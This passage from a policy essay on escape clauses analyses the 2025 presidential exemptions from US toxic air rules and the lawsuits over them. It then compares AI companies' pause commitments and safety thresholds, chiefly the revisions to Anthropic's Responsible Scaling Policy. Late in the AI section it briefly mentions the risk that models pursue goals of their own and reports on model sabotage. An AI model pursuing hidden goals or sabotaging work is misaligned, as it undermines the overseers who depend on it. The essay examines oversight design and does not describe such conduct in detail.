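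| US grid security, until Order No. 919 takes effect | A regional body, for each company | When the company can comply or the standard changes | Exceptions, companies and devices | Sharp fall through rewriting, then a steady share of about a third |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | The other treaty parties, on expert advice | Every year | Tonnes | Down more than 97% in the United States from 2005 to 2016 |

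The program that shrank most is the only one in which outsiders decided on a stated quantity every year and required research into alternatives. The most widely used program lets the party that owes the duty excuse itself for six years at a time. The other two fell between these extremes. The grid exceptions needed outside approval but did not expire each year, and the electronics exemptions had end dates that a pending application could suspend.

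This pattern fits the argument about incentives, because a company or country that has to justify a smaller amount each year gains more from finding a substitute. But four programs are too few to show that the design caused the difference. Methyl bromide had a limited number of users, and other fumigants came on the market during those years. Rivers recover slowly no matter who approves the exemption. Causation may also run the other way, if governments accept strict yearly reviews mainly where they expect to need the exception only briefly. Annual reviews are also expensive. They are practical for a few dozen uses of one gas, but Europe has far too many water bodies for other governments to examine each one every year.

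High use can also mean that the rule was wrong. Peter Schuck (1984), in *When the Exception Becomes the Rule*, studied the US government's controls on oil prices and supplies in the 1970s. The energy agency could excuse a company to prevent "special hardship, inequity, or unfair distribution of burdens", and many refiners applied. The office that heard their cases developed standard methods for calculating each refiner's relief, including comparisons with its past profits. In his subtitle, Schuck calls this the "formulation of energy policy through an exceptions process".

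An office that applies one formula to every similar company has in effect written a new rule, without the public notice and comment that a rule usually requires. But the agency can also learn from the applications where its original rule does not work. If dozens of refiners of the same kind claim the same hardship, the drafters probably misjudged that kind of refiner. That is a good reason to consider revising the rule, as ACUS advises.

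An overseer who finds that exceptions are common can start by looking at comparable parties that have no relief. If most of those parties comply, the target was realistic and the authority is probably excusing too many others. If the excused parties share a feature they cannot change, such as a door controller that cannot count failed log-ins, writing a separate rule for them would be more honest than repeatedly renewing their exceptions. If almost nobody complies despite real efforts, the target needs to change.

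Changing a target because exceptions have become routine also ends those exceptions, so the agency should publish how many ended and what the excused parties must now do instead. When NERC rewrote its standards, some 3,500 exceptions were due to lapse at once, and we cannot tell from the figures whether the grid lost any protection as a result.

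## Recognising an escape clause used for other ends

Exceptions can become routine over many years without anybody planning it, but an authority can also use an escape clause for something the legislature did not write it for the first time it is used. Measures of drift do not detect this, because a previously unused clause has no renewal rate. No president used section 112(i)(4) of the US Clean Air Act before 2025, when President Donald Trump used it seven times to excuse more than 180 industrial plants from new limits on toxic air pollution.

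Environmental groups say he used the clause to suspend rules his administration wanted to repeal. Much of the detailed evidence comes from those groups, which are suing him, so it should be read with some care.

### Two conditions and a renewable term

Section 112 covers 188 "hazardous air pollutants", such as mercury and benzene. Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which opened one of the lawsuits, quotes the clause. The president may exempt "any stationary source", meaning a fixed plant, from a section 112 standard for up to two years if he determines that "the technology to implement such standard is not available" and that the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States. He can renew it for two years at a time, as often as he likes, and must report each exemption and renewal to Congress.

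Unlike section 55.7, the clause does not mention an application, a burden of proof, public comment or a substitute duty, and it has no backstop date. Congress may have thought that the national security condition would keep its use rare. A clear case for using it would be a factory that is the only maker of some part for the navy and has ordered a filter that the manufacturer cannot deliver before the deadline.

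Section 112 also does less to force new technology than the 1970 car limits did. EPA bases the minimum limit for an industry on what its best-performing plants already achieve, so some plant has usually met a limit before it becomes law. In 1972, by contrast, only one test car had met the limits that Ruckelshaus refused to suspend. EPA can set a stricter limit if it finds one "achievable", taking cost into account. Existing plants usually get up to three years to comply, and EPA can give an individual plant one more year to install equipment.

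### Exemptions by email

On March 12, 2025, EPA announced that it would reconsider 32 regulations, including nine on toxic air pollution. It invited plants to request presidential exemptions from the nine. Around March 24, it opened a mailbox for the requests, which were due by March 31, according to the Greater-Birmingham Alliance to Stop Pollution's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in another of the lawsuits.

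A company did not have to fill in an application to request an exemption. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) reports on 3,000 pages of emails about the exemptions, which ProPublica obtained through public records requests. EPA told ProPublica that its air quality experts played no meaningful role in deciding which plants received exemptions. EPA passed the companies' requests to the White House, and Trump granted them by signing proclamations.

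Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), an article by a lawyer in the cases, lists the proclamations in order:

| Date | Industry | Plants exempted | Share of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coal-fired power | 68 | About a third |
| July 2025 | Coal-fired power | 3 more | |
| July 2025 | Chemicals | 50 | About a quarter |
| July 2025 | Sterilization of medical equipment | 40 | Nearly half |
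| July 2025 | Taconite (iron ore) processing | All | All |
| October 2025 | Copper smelting | 1 | One of two |
| November 2025 | Coke, a fuel made from coal for steelmaking | 11 | All |
| July 2026 | Chemicals | 20 more | |

The July 2025 chemicals proclamation listed 52 plants, but two appear to be duplicates. Lipton and Joselow (2026) reported in *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* that the total had reached 202 plants in 39 states and Puerto Rico by October 2026.

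### What the president found, and why

Trump made almost the same finding in every proclamation. He wrote that the technology to implement the rule "is not available" because it "does not exist in a commercially viable form" sufficient for compliance. He then determined that the exemption was in the interests of national security.

The phrase "commercially viable" is looser than the statute's wording. A device that works only in a laboratory is not commercially viable, and most people would agree that it is not available either. But a company could also say that a device is not commercially viable when it can buy the device and would rather not pay for it. In the coke proclamation, Trump went further and objected that the technology did not exist in a "cost-effective form". That is a claim of economic infeasibility, but the clause does not mention cost. EPA is supposed to consider cost earlier,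 when it decides whether a stricter limit is achievable.

The administration's public explanations also focus on what compliance would do to the plants. White House spokesperson Taylor Rogers said the sterilizer rule would probably have forced plants to close, "seriously disrupting the supply of medical equipment and undermining our national security", according to AJC's *Lawsuit targets exemptions Trump granted to Georgia plants using toxic gas* (2026). KBIA's *Communities worry for their health after Trump weakens pollution limits* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the 2024 rules put important plants at risk of shutdown, or of large investments that might not achieve compliance anyway. In the coke proclamation, Trump wrote that the schedule would put plants in an "impossible position".

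A president could reasonably treat a shortage of sterile medical equipment as a matter of national security, but that would satisfy only one of the clause's two conditions. The other is that the technology needed to comply is unavailable. If a plant could buy that technology and chose to close instead, the exemption would be unlawful, however bad the shortage.

### The evidence on coal plants and sterilizers

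The 2024 rule for coal plants tightened limits on mercury and on other toxic metals such as arsenic. EPA's own evidence shows that most of the industry, including most of the exempted plants, had already installed the necessary technology, according to *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al.* by the Natural Resources Defense Council, one of the groups suing. When EPA proposed to repeal the rule in the summer of 2025, it acknowledged that all but one plant could meet the limit on arsenic and similar metals with existing controls. If so, at most one of the 71 exempted plants needed relief from that limit. EPA's acknowledgement did not cover the mercury limit, so it does not show that all 71 could have met the whole rule.

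The timing also makes the finding hard to defend. The exemptions run from July 2027, when the stricter limits would have applied, until July 2029. Trump decided in April 2025 that technology would be unavailable more than two years later. EPA also had to forecast in 1972, when it judged cars for the 1975 model year, but it published its test data and formula.

NRDC's evidence of harm so far is weaker. *A Free Pass to Polluters* attributes a rise in coal-plant pollution in 2025 to the exemptions, but the stricter limits were not yet in force, so the exemptions did not lift any limit that applied that year. They could still have removed a reason to install or run controls early.

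The 2024 rule for sterilizers required plants to cut their emissions of ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, by about 90%. About 40 of the country's roughly 90 plants asked for exemptions, and about 40 received them. Truthout's *New Lawsuit Challenges Trump’s Exemptions for Polluters* (2026) reports that many companies had already begun to install monitors and pollution controls. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Medical Sterilizer Plant Emission Exemption Draws Suit* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that several exempted plants already have the technology. Just Security's article adds that some exempted coal plants and sterilizers had reported emissions low enough to meet the new limits.

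A low reading does not prove that a plant can stay under the limit every day, as the carmakers' experience with car 333 suggests. Plants that had ordered equipment might also have needed more time to install it. Either problem could justify an extension for a particular plant, but someone would have to check that plant's figures. About half of the sterilizers received no exemption, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that the technology does not exist. The exemptions appear to have depended more on which plants asked for them than on what the plants could do.

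### Duties that need no new equipment

Trump exempted plants from some rules that do not depend on new technology. The chemicals rule, for example, requires more frequent checks for leaks and forbids companies from delaying repairs or bypassing control equipment, according to NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*.

The coke rule is the clearest example. Coke plants heat coal in rows of ovens, and toxic gases escape if the oven doors leak. The rule required one type of plant to have no leaking doors, which workers check by eye every day. SunCoke owns all five plants of that type, and EPA wrote that it was merely adopting the company's existing practice. EPA also set 17 new limits for pollutants such as mercury and hydrogen cyanide, and concluded that every plant could meet them without installing controls.

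Trump exempted all 11 plants from every deadline in the rule. He wrote that the testing and monitoring relied on technologies that were not practically available, or that plants could not use safely and consistently. That might be true of some instruments. Byproduct coke plants, the other type, also had to sample the air at their boundaries for benzene, using special tubes and laboratory analysis. But the argument cannot apply to a worker's visual check of a door.

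### Can one finding cover a whole industry?

The text of the clause gives some support to both sides. The plaintiffs stress that it allows the president to exempt "any stationary source", which suggests that he should consider each plant separately. The duty to report to Congress on each exemption also suggests this. But the clause requires that the technology "to implement such standard" be unavailable, and that phrase refers to the standard, not to a plant. If a standard needed a device that nobody made, every plant would have the same problem, and the president could reasonably make one finding for all of them.

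The plaintiffs in the coke case reply that EPA must base its minimum limits on what the best plants have achieved, and can set stricter limits only if it finds them achievable. They argue that a president who finds that nobody can comply is therefore overruling EPA, without the evidence and public comment that EPA needs to change a rule. On this view, the clause is for a plant that cannot get technology that others use.

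This reading gives the clause a sensible purpose, but it may be too strict. EPA can misjudge what an industry can do, and a supplier can go out of business after EPA issues the rule. A president who made an industry-wide finding for such a reason could explain what had changed since EPA's decision. The 2025 proclamations do not identify which device is missing for which requirement at each plant.

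### Can a court review the president's decision?

The Justice Department argues that courts have no power to review the exemptions because the clause applies "if the President determines" that the two conditions hold. In January 2026 it also argued that the groups lack standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that every exempted plant harmed them, according to Law360's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services et al v. Donald Trump et al*.

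The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the usual law for challenging federal agencies does not cover the president, so the groups rely on an older power of the courts to stop officials who act *ultra vires*, or beyond their legal authority. Another part of the Clean Air Act lets the president approve certain variances for new plants in the national interest and bars courts from reviewing his finding. The groups' best textual argument is that section 112(i)(4) contains no such bar. The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning in *Committee for a Better Arvin* when it refused to read a feasibility exemption into the Act.

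The government can point to *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court would not review the president's decision to close military bases. The groups reply that the base-closing law simply let the president approve or disapprove a list, while section 112(i)(4) sets conditions. Judges often decide whether pollution controls are "available", as the D.C. Circuit did in the car case. The national security condition is much harder for a court to test, and the groups concentrate on technology.

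Even if the court agrees to review the exemptions, showing that Trump was probably wrong will not be enough for the groups to win. In this kind of case, a court normally asks whether an official clearly exceeded the limits of the statute. It might therefore uphold a finding based on weak evidence but reject an exemption from inspecting oven doors.

In a related dispute in September 2026, the D.C. Circuit rejected emergency orders that had kept an old coal plant in Michigan open, as Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'* describes. The court called the emergency power in that statute a "narrow, last-resort backstop". The Energy Department issued those orders, however, so the ruling does not settle whether a court can review the president's own finding.

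### Suspending a rule while repealing it

A new administration may change its predecessor's rules, but it has to propose the change, take comments and explain its reasons, which can take years. Under the Clean Air Act, a rule stays in force while EPA reconsiders it in response to objections, except that EPA or a court can suspend it for up to three months. The presidential exemption lasts two years.

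The groups therefore argue that the exemptions are a way around the three-month limit. The timing supports them, because EPA invited requests for exemption the same month it announced the reconsideration. It repealed the 2024 coal rule in February 2026 and proposed to weaken the sterilizer limits in March (Mehta, 2026, *EPA Aims To Lift Biden-Era Ethylene Oxide Limits*). In July, Trump exempted 20 more chemical plants while EPA was preparing to rewrite the rule that covers them (Grist, *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled*).

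Companies have a reasonable argument for this kind of delay. Ameren, which owns the Labadie coal plant in Missouri, told KBIA that the exemption saved its customers from paying for work that "ultimately proved unnecessary". But the work became unnecessary because EPA repealed the rule, not because the equipment did not exist. Ameren is arguing for a delay while EPA reconsiders a rule, and Congress had already decided that three months was long enough for that.

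### EPA's own delay for coke plants

EPA first tried to delay the coke rule itself, and had to defend its reasons. Most of the rule took effect on July 7, 2025. The next day, without first taking comments, EPA postponed most of the requirements for two years because it thought some deadlines were "infeasible". It then invited comments, and the coke industry sent extensive comments supporting the delay.

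In August several environmental groups asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down or suspend the delay. EPA did not file a brief in defense. In September it told the court that its information did not show that plants would have exceeded the standards under the original dates. On October 2 it withdrew the delay, having found no evidence of "significant immediate compliance challenges", so the court never had to rule on the delay.

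Seven weeks later Trump gave the same plants two extra years on every deadline. EPA's finding does not legally bind him, since the clause depends on the president's determination. He could also have had information that EPA lacked, but he did not publish any. The groups call the reversal evidence of bad faith.

EPA's delay lasted less than three months once the agency had to consider comments and face a court, while the president's exemption has lasted about a year without either test. The ordinary procedure for EPA rules therefore adds a lot to a condition like "not available". Without that procedure, relief based on the same weak claim can stay in force for its full term.

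### Where the lawsuits stand

The groups have filed five lawsuits in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. As of mid-November 2026, the available court records showed no ruling on whether the exemptions are lawful.

Judge Paul Friedman paused the coal case, filed in June 2025, that September because EPA expected to repeal the rule, which could leave nothing to decide. The groups objected that EPA could "perpetually dodge review", and 12 states supported them, but in November Friedman refused to restart the case. It has been on hold again since March 2026, according to Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*, a case record in a database of US lawsuits. This time the groups agreed to the pause. If a court strikes down the repeal, the 2024 limits will return and the exemptions will matter again.

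The other four cases concern chemical plants, sterilizers, coke plants and taconite plants. Judge Christopher Cooper combined them in March 2026 to settle the legal questions they share, and they moved to Friedman in April. French and Coombe (2026) report in *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump* that the parties finished their scheduled briefs on May 22. Friedman may first decide only whether the court can hear the cases, but the plaintiffs in the chemicals case have also asked him to rule on the exemptions themselves.

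Delay helps the exempted plants, because an appeal could easily outlast the coke exemptions, which end in July 2027 for most requirements and January 2028 for the rest. If the groups eventually win, a plant that has gone two years without complying does not have to make up for the extra pollution.

### Signs that an outside reader can check

A reader can compare an exemption with the reason given for it without knowing anyone's motives. The 2025 exemptions suggest four things to look for.

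- **Findings without a technical record.** Look for the name of the missing technology, the test results and the suppliers the authority asked. Ruckelshaus published his reasoning for each group of engines in 1973, so critics could challenge his 95% standard. Some national security evidence has to stay secret, but there is rarely a reason to hide the fact that nobody sells a filter.

- **No facility-by-facility analysis.** Compare the reasons given for different plants. If a finding about medical sterilizers would read the same with "coke ovens" put in, it probably does not depend on the facts of either industry. One finding can be enough when every plant needs the same missing device, but then the authority should be able to name the device.

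- **No substitute duty.** An authority that expects the technology to arrive has reason to ask for progress reports, proof of orders or interim limits. Section 112(i)(4) does not require any of these, so their absence is a weaker sign here than it would be under section 55.7. It also matters what limit applies during the exemption. Coal plants still have to meet the older mercury limit, but taconite plants have no other federal mercury limit to fall back on.

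- **Relief wider than the stated obstacle.** List the rule's requirements and mark the ones that need the missing technology. Then list the plants and mark the ones that already comply. If a monitor is unavailable, the authority can excuse plants from using that monitor and leave the daily door inspections in place. A legislature can make this check easy by requiring the authority to publish both lists with every exemption.

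## Pause commitments and safety thresholds in AI companies' policies

The president's exemptions relaxed duties that the law had placed on industrial plants, whereas AI companies write many of their own safety duties and so can change them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI. Laws in California, New York and the EU have begun to require policies like these.

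### From capability test to pause

Most of these documents contain an if-then policy, a published rule that requires stated safeguards if an AI model reaches a stated capability, called a safety threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons.

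The company tests its models for this ability. If a model has it, the company needs stronger safeguards. For weapons, these include classifiers, which are programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. They also include security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. If the safeguards are not ready, the company does not release the model. If the model would be dangerous even unreleased, because someone could steal it, the company must also stop training. A promise to stop in this way is called a pause commitment.

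Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold is often the hardest step. Anthropic (2026), explaining a major rewrite of its policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they are harmless, but passing does not show that a model would help someone in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial ends. In these cases Anthropic has applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

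### Two opposite defaults

When a required technology isn't ready, an escape clause relaxes the requirement, while a pause commitment stops the activity. In 1973, EPA let carmakers sell dirtier cars for another year after they showed that they might not have enough working catalytic converters. Under a pause commitment, an AI company with no working safeguard has to keep its model off the market.

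A pause commitment reverses the incentive that weakens many escape clauses. A carmaker that expected relief had less reason to do research, while an AI company that cannot sell its model until a safeguard works has a strong reason to build it. Anthropic says its policy worked this way for the weapons safeguards and pushed it to develop better classifiers.

An AI company, however, is tempted at a different step. It gains by showing that its model is not dangerous, while a carmaker gains by showing that the required technology does not exist. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for changing its policy. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Overseers should therefore examine the capability tests most closely, because a test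 that fails to bring out everything a model can do will understate the danger.

Many pause commitments also have an exit, usually one that applies if competitors go ahead without similar safeguards. Suppose that a safeguard would cost 40 to develop, and that holding the model back for lack of it would cost 120. A company that is sure to keep its promise develops the safeguard. Now let the company release the model anyway if a rival releases a similar one without safeguards, and let *r* be the probability that this happens. The expected cost of skipping the research falls to:

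120 × (1 − *r*)

This is less than 40 once *r* is above two thirds, so the company skips the research. The pause commitment now works like an ordinary escape clause. A company can use it only if its own research fails and a rival goes ahead. But the second condition is weak protection in a close race, where every company can cite the others as its reason to continue.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

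The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build them before it could follow the safety procedures for their level.

A footnote in Anthropic's policy contained what Williams and Freund call an "escape clause". The clause was very narrow at first. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that it was "likely to lead to imminent global catastrophe if not stopped", and if AI would help in the defense.

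The second version, of October 2024, made the escape clause much broader. Anthropic could now lower its requirements if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. These obligations resemble the penalty that Rosendorff and Milner recommend for escape clauses in trade treaties, but Anthropic would decide both whether to use the clause and whether it had done enough in return.

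Few people outside the company seem to have paid much attention to the footnote. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that it was unclear when the policy would make Anthropic pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, told Mowshowitz's readers that Anthropic employees had described the policy to him as binding more than a dozen times.

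Anthropic also reported how well it had followed the first version. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026) lists four lapses:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- Tests in one area were not designed to show a sixfold buffer, meaning roughly that a model would still be below the threshold after training with six times as much effective computing power.

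Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had done more than minimal harm to safety, which is plausible for a three-day delay. But the new version of its policy doubled the interval between tests to six months and made the buffer a goal instead of a requirement. The company had good technical reasons for both changes, since rushed tests were worse and nobody could calculate the buffer with confidence. An overseer should still note that Anthropic relaxed two duties soon after missing them.

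The pause commitment survived these revisions. The opening of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

### Why version 3.0 dropped it

Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, removed that sentence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." They include security at RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. The company kept its existing weapons safeguards.

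Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the others. Anthropic also pointed to its ambiguous tests and to a political climate hostile to regulation.

Anthropic also cited technical infeasibility. RAND, a research organization, had described the next level of security, Level 5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had never fully defined its higher safety levels, but it expected them to involve safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Under the original policy, that would have been a reason to stop, but Anthropic changed the policy instead, much as New York's legislature changed a climate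 target that the state was going to miss. The company acknowledged that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's intent.

Habryka thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and agreed with abandoning it, but he wanted Anthropic held to account for a promise that had helped it recruit staff and calm its critics. Mowshowitz made a similar argument and thanked the company for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. He also worried that "you should see one of the other guys" would become an excuse to proceed whatever the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote that he had never believed the policy.

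Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged what politics and coordination would look like by 2026, and that the new commitments to publish information had "some heft". Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exit. Using the exit would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an open change to either. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Gersbach and Glazer described the same problem of a threat too expensive to carry out.

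I find the case for honesty stronger than the case about competition. Anthropic wrote in February, and again in July, that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It relaxed its pause commitment based on this forecast, without giving a probability or explaining what it would have lost by pausing for a few months. EPA lost in court in 1973 because it had not shown that its forecast was reliable, but no court will review Anthropic's.

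### The duty to delay that is left

The latest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Its Appendix A lists three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors:

1. *Anthropic is in the lead.* If it has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it must be able to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it can.
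2. *All the competitors are careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay until it does.
3. *One competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could match it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

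A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. It crosses that threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI "dramatically" speeds up overall progress, meaning to roughly double the usual rate. For example, if larger computers and better methods normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one and make training 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

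Appendix A does not require a delay when a model reaches the weapons threshold, even if the model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist. Anthropic promises to keep its weapons safeguards at least as strong as they are now, but Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep that promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

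Under the first duty, Anthropic must delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so rivals' progress can end the delay. If Anthropic were four months ahead and its rivals kept working, the delay would last about four months at most, even if no one had found the missing safeguard.

The second duty applies only if every serious competitor has strong safeguards. If there are five competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of having them, the chance that all five do is 33% (0.8⁵). A single competitor without strong safeguards releases Anthropic from the duty, whereas under an industry-wide test of technical infeasibility, a single company that complies keeps the duty in force for everyone. Mowshowitz describes the new policy as letting Anthropic reach dangerous thresholds first. This is slightly overstated, because a clear leader has to delay, but it is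 nearly accurate for a company slightly ahead of a careless rival.

Appendix A also reverses the burden of proof. Section 55.7, the offshore air rule, requires a company to comply even if its evidence is inconclusive. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies, and it admits that in many cases "we will not have enough information".

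Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decisions. If the argument that rivals' models already pose the same risk plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The trust has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors and how that affected its decision. The 2024 exit lacked these useful conditions.

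Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge it. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so the board may decide before they finish. Anthropic says it eventually wants the review to come first. A separate yearly review by a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

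### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Models with "High" capability need strong safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development. An internal safety group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions.

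The framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which could be met when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. The last condition is weaker than it looks because it compares OpenAI's safeguards with the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and the rival's rate 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective, and only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent that.

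Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" and ties safeguards to them. In the February 2025 version, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether other organizations adopted them too, but set no test for deciding when they had failed to do so. A year later, Anthropic made much the same division between its own commitments and recommendations for the industry, with more detail about when its duties apply. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, adding a threshold for AI that could manipulate people on a large scale.

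The exits compare as follows:

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for relief | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic has no significant lead, and lacks strong evidence that all its close rivals are careful | A rival has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Other organizations do not adopt similar safeguards |
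| Who decides | Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal group | Google DeepMind |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | The safeguards stay | No duty to delay | The safeguards stay | No rule stated |
| Form of relief | Lower safeguards | Development and release continue | Lower safeguards, but above the rival's | The company need not adopt some safeguards |
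| End date | None | None, but the duty returns if its conditions are met | None | None |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Compulsory in two cases | At the company's discretion | At the company's discretion |

None of the four has a backstop date, and in each the company decides whether to excuse itself from its own duty. Countries also decide this for themselves under EU water law, but the Commission and the courts can object.

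### Do the policies drift?

The measures of drift used for rivers and power grids do not work well here, because no company has a list of exceptions to count. What can be counted is changes to the policy. Anthropic publishes a changelog, and has revised its policy eight times in less than three years:

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Wider competitor exit; tests every six months instead of three; a threshold for autonomous AI now prompts only more testing | New threshold for AI research; Anthropic must argue that a model is far from each threshold |
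| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause commitment; some future safeguards become recommendations | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, some outside review |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Narrower reading of the AI research threshold | Nothing |
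| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Weapons threshold requires more help from the model | The same threshold covers less deadly weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold narrower again; fewer staff see complete risk reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has cut material |

By this count, seven of the eight revisions loosened something and six tightened something, though the classification takes some judgement. Anthropic calls version 3.1 a clarification, and it did settle an ambiguity about whether "doubling" referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity. The weapons threshold loosened in one respect and tightened in another. Version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" a team cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a model has to be able to stand in for a scarce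 specialist to be covered, but harm on the scale of COVID-19 is enough.

Counting the changes also gives the loss of the pause commitment the same weight as a change in who may read a report. Since February 2026, the duties that became stricter have mostly concerned what Anthropic publishes and who reviews it, while those that became looser have mostly concerned what would make it stop.

Three of the changes came shortly before a threshold mattered. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in March 2025, less than two months before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards on May 22. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the activation. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that ruling out that its models had crossed one of its AI research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic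 to explain how it had reduced the risk that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed both the threshold and that requirement.

One would expect this timing from a company avoiding its own rules, but it also has an innocent explanation. People find the flaws in a rule when they first have to apply it, so they revise it then. Anthropic gave reasons for the insider change, including that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model rather than from a few employees stealing it. It also kept publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models after it became hard to rule out that they had reached the research threshold. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, but the innocent one would be easier to believe if changes took effect only after a delay of, say, six months.

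Eight revisions by one company are not enough to generalize about such policies. There is no similar company that kept its pause commitment to compare with Anthropic, and the three companies watch and copy one another, so they are not independent cases. Anthropic also has the fullest public changelog, which makes it easier to criticize than a company that changes its policy quietly.

One of Anthropic's newer rules deals with infeasibility. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company sets public safety goals and promises to "strive to avoid" lowering one "because we simply can't execute". Few regulators' escape clauses rule out that excuse, although the word "strive" leaves Anthropic room to use it. The record so far is short. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal, an automated way to find weaknesses in its weapons classifiers,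 almost three months early. Anthropic itself had set the goal, estimated moderate odds of meeting it, and judged the result.

### The pauses of 2026

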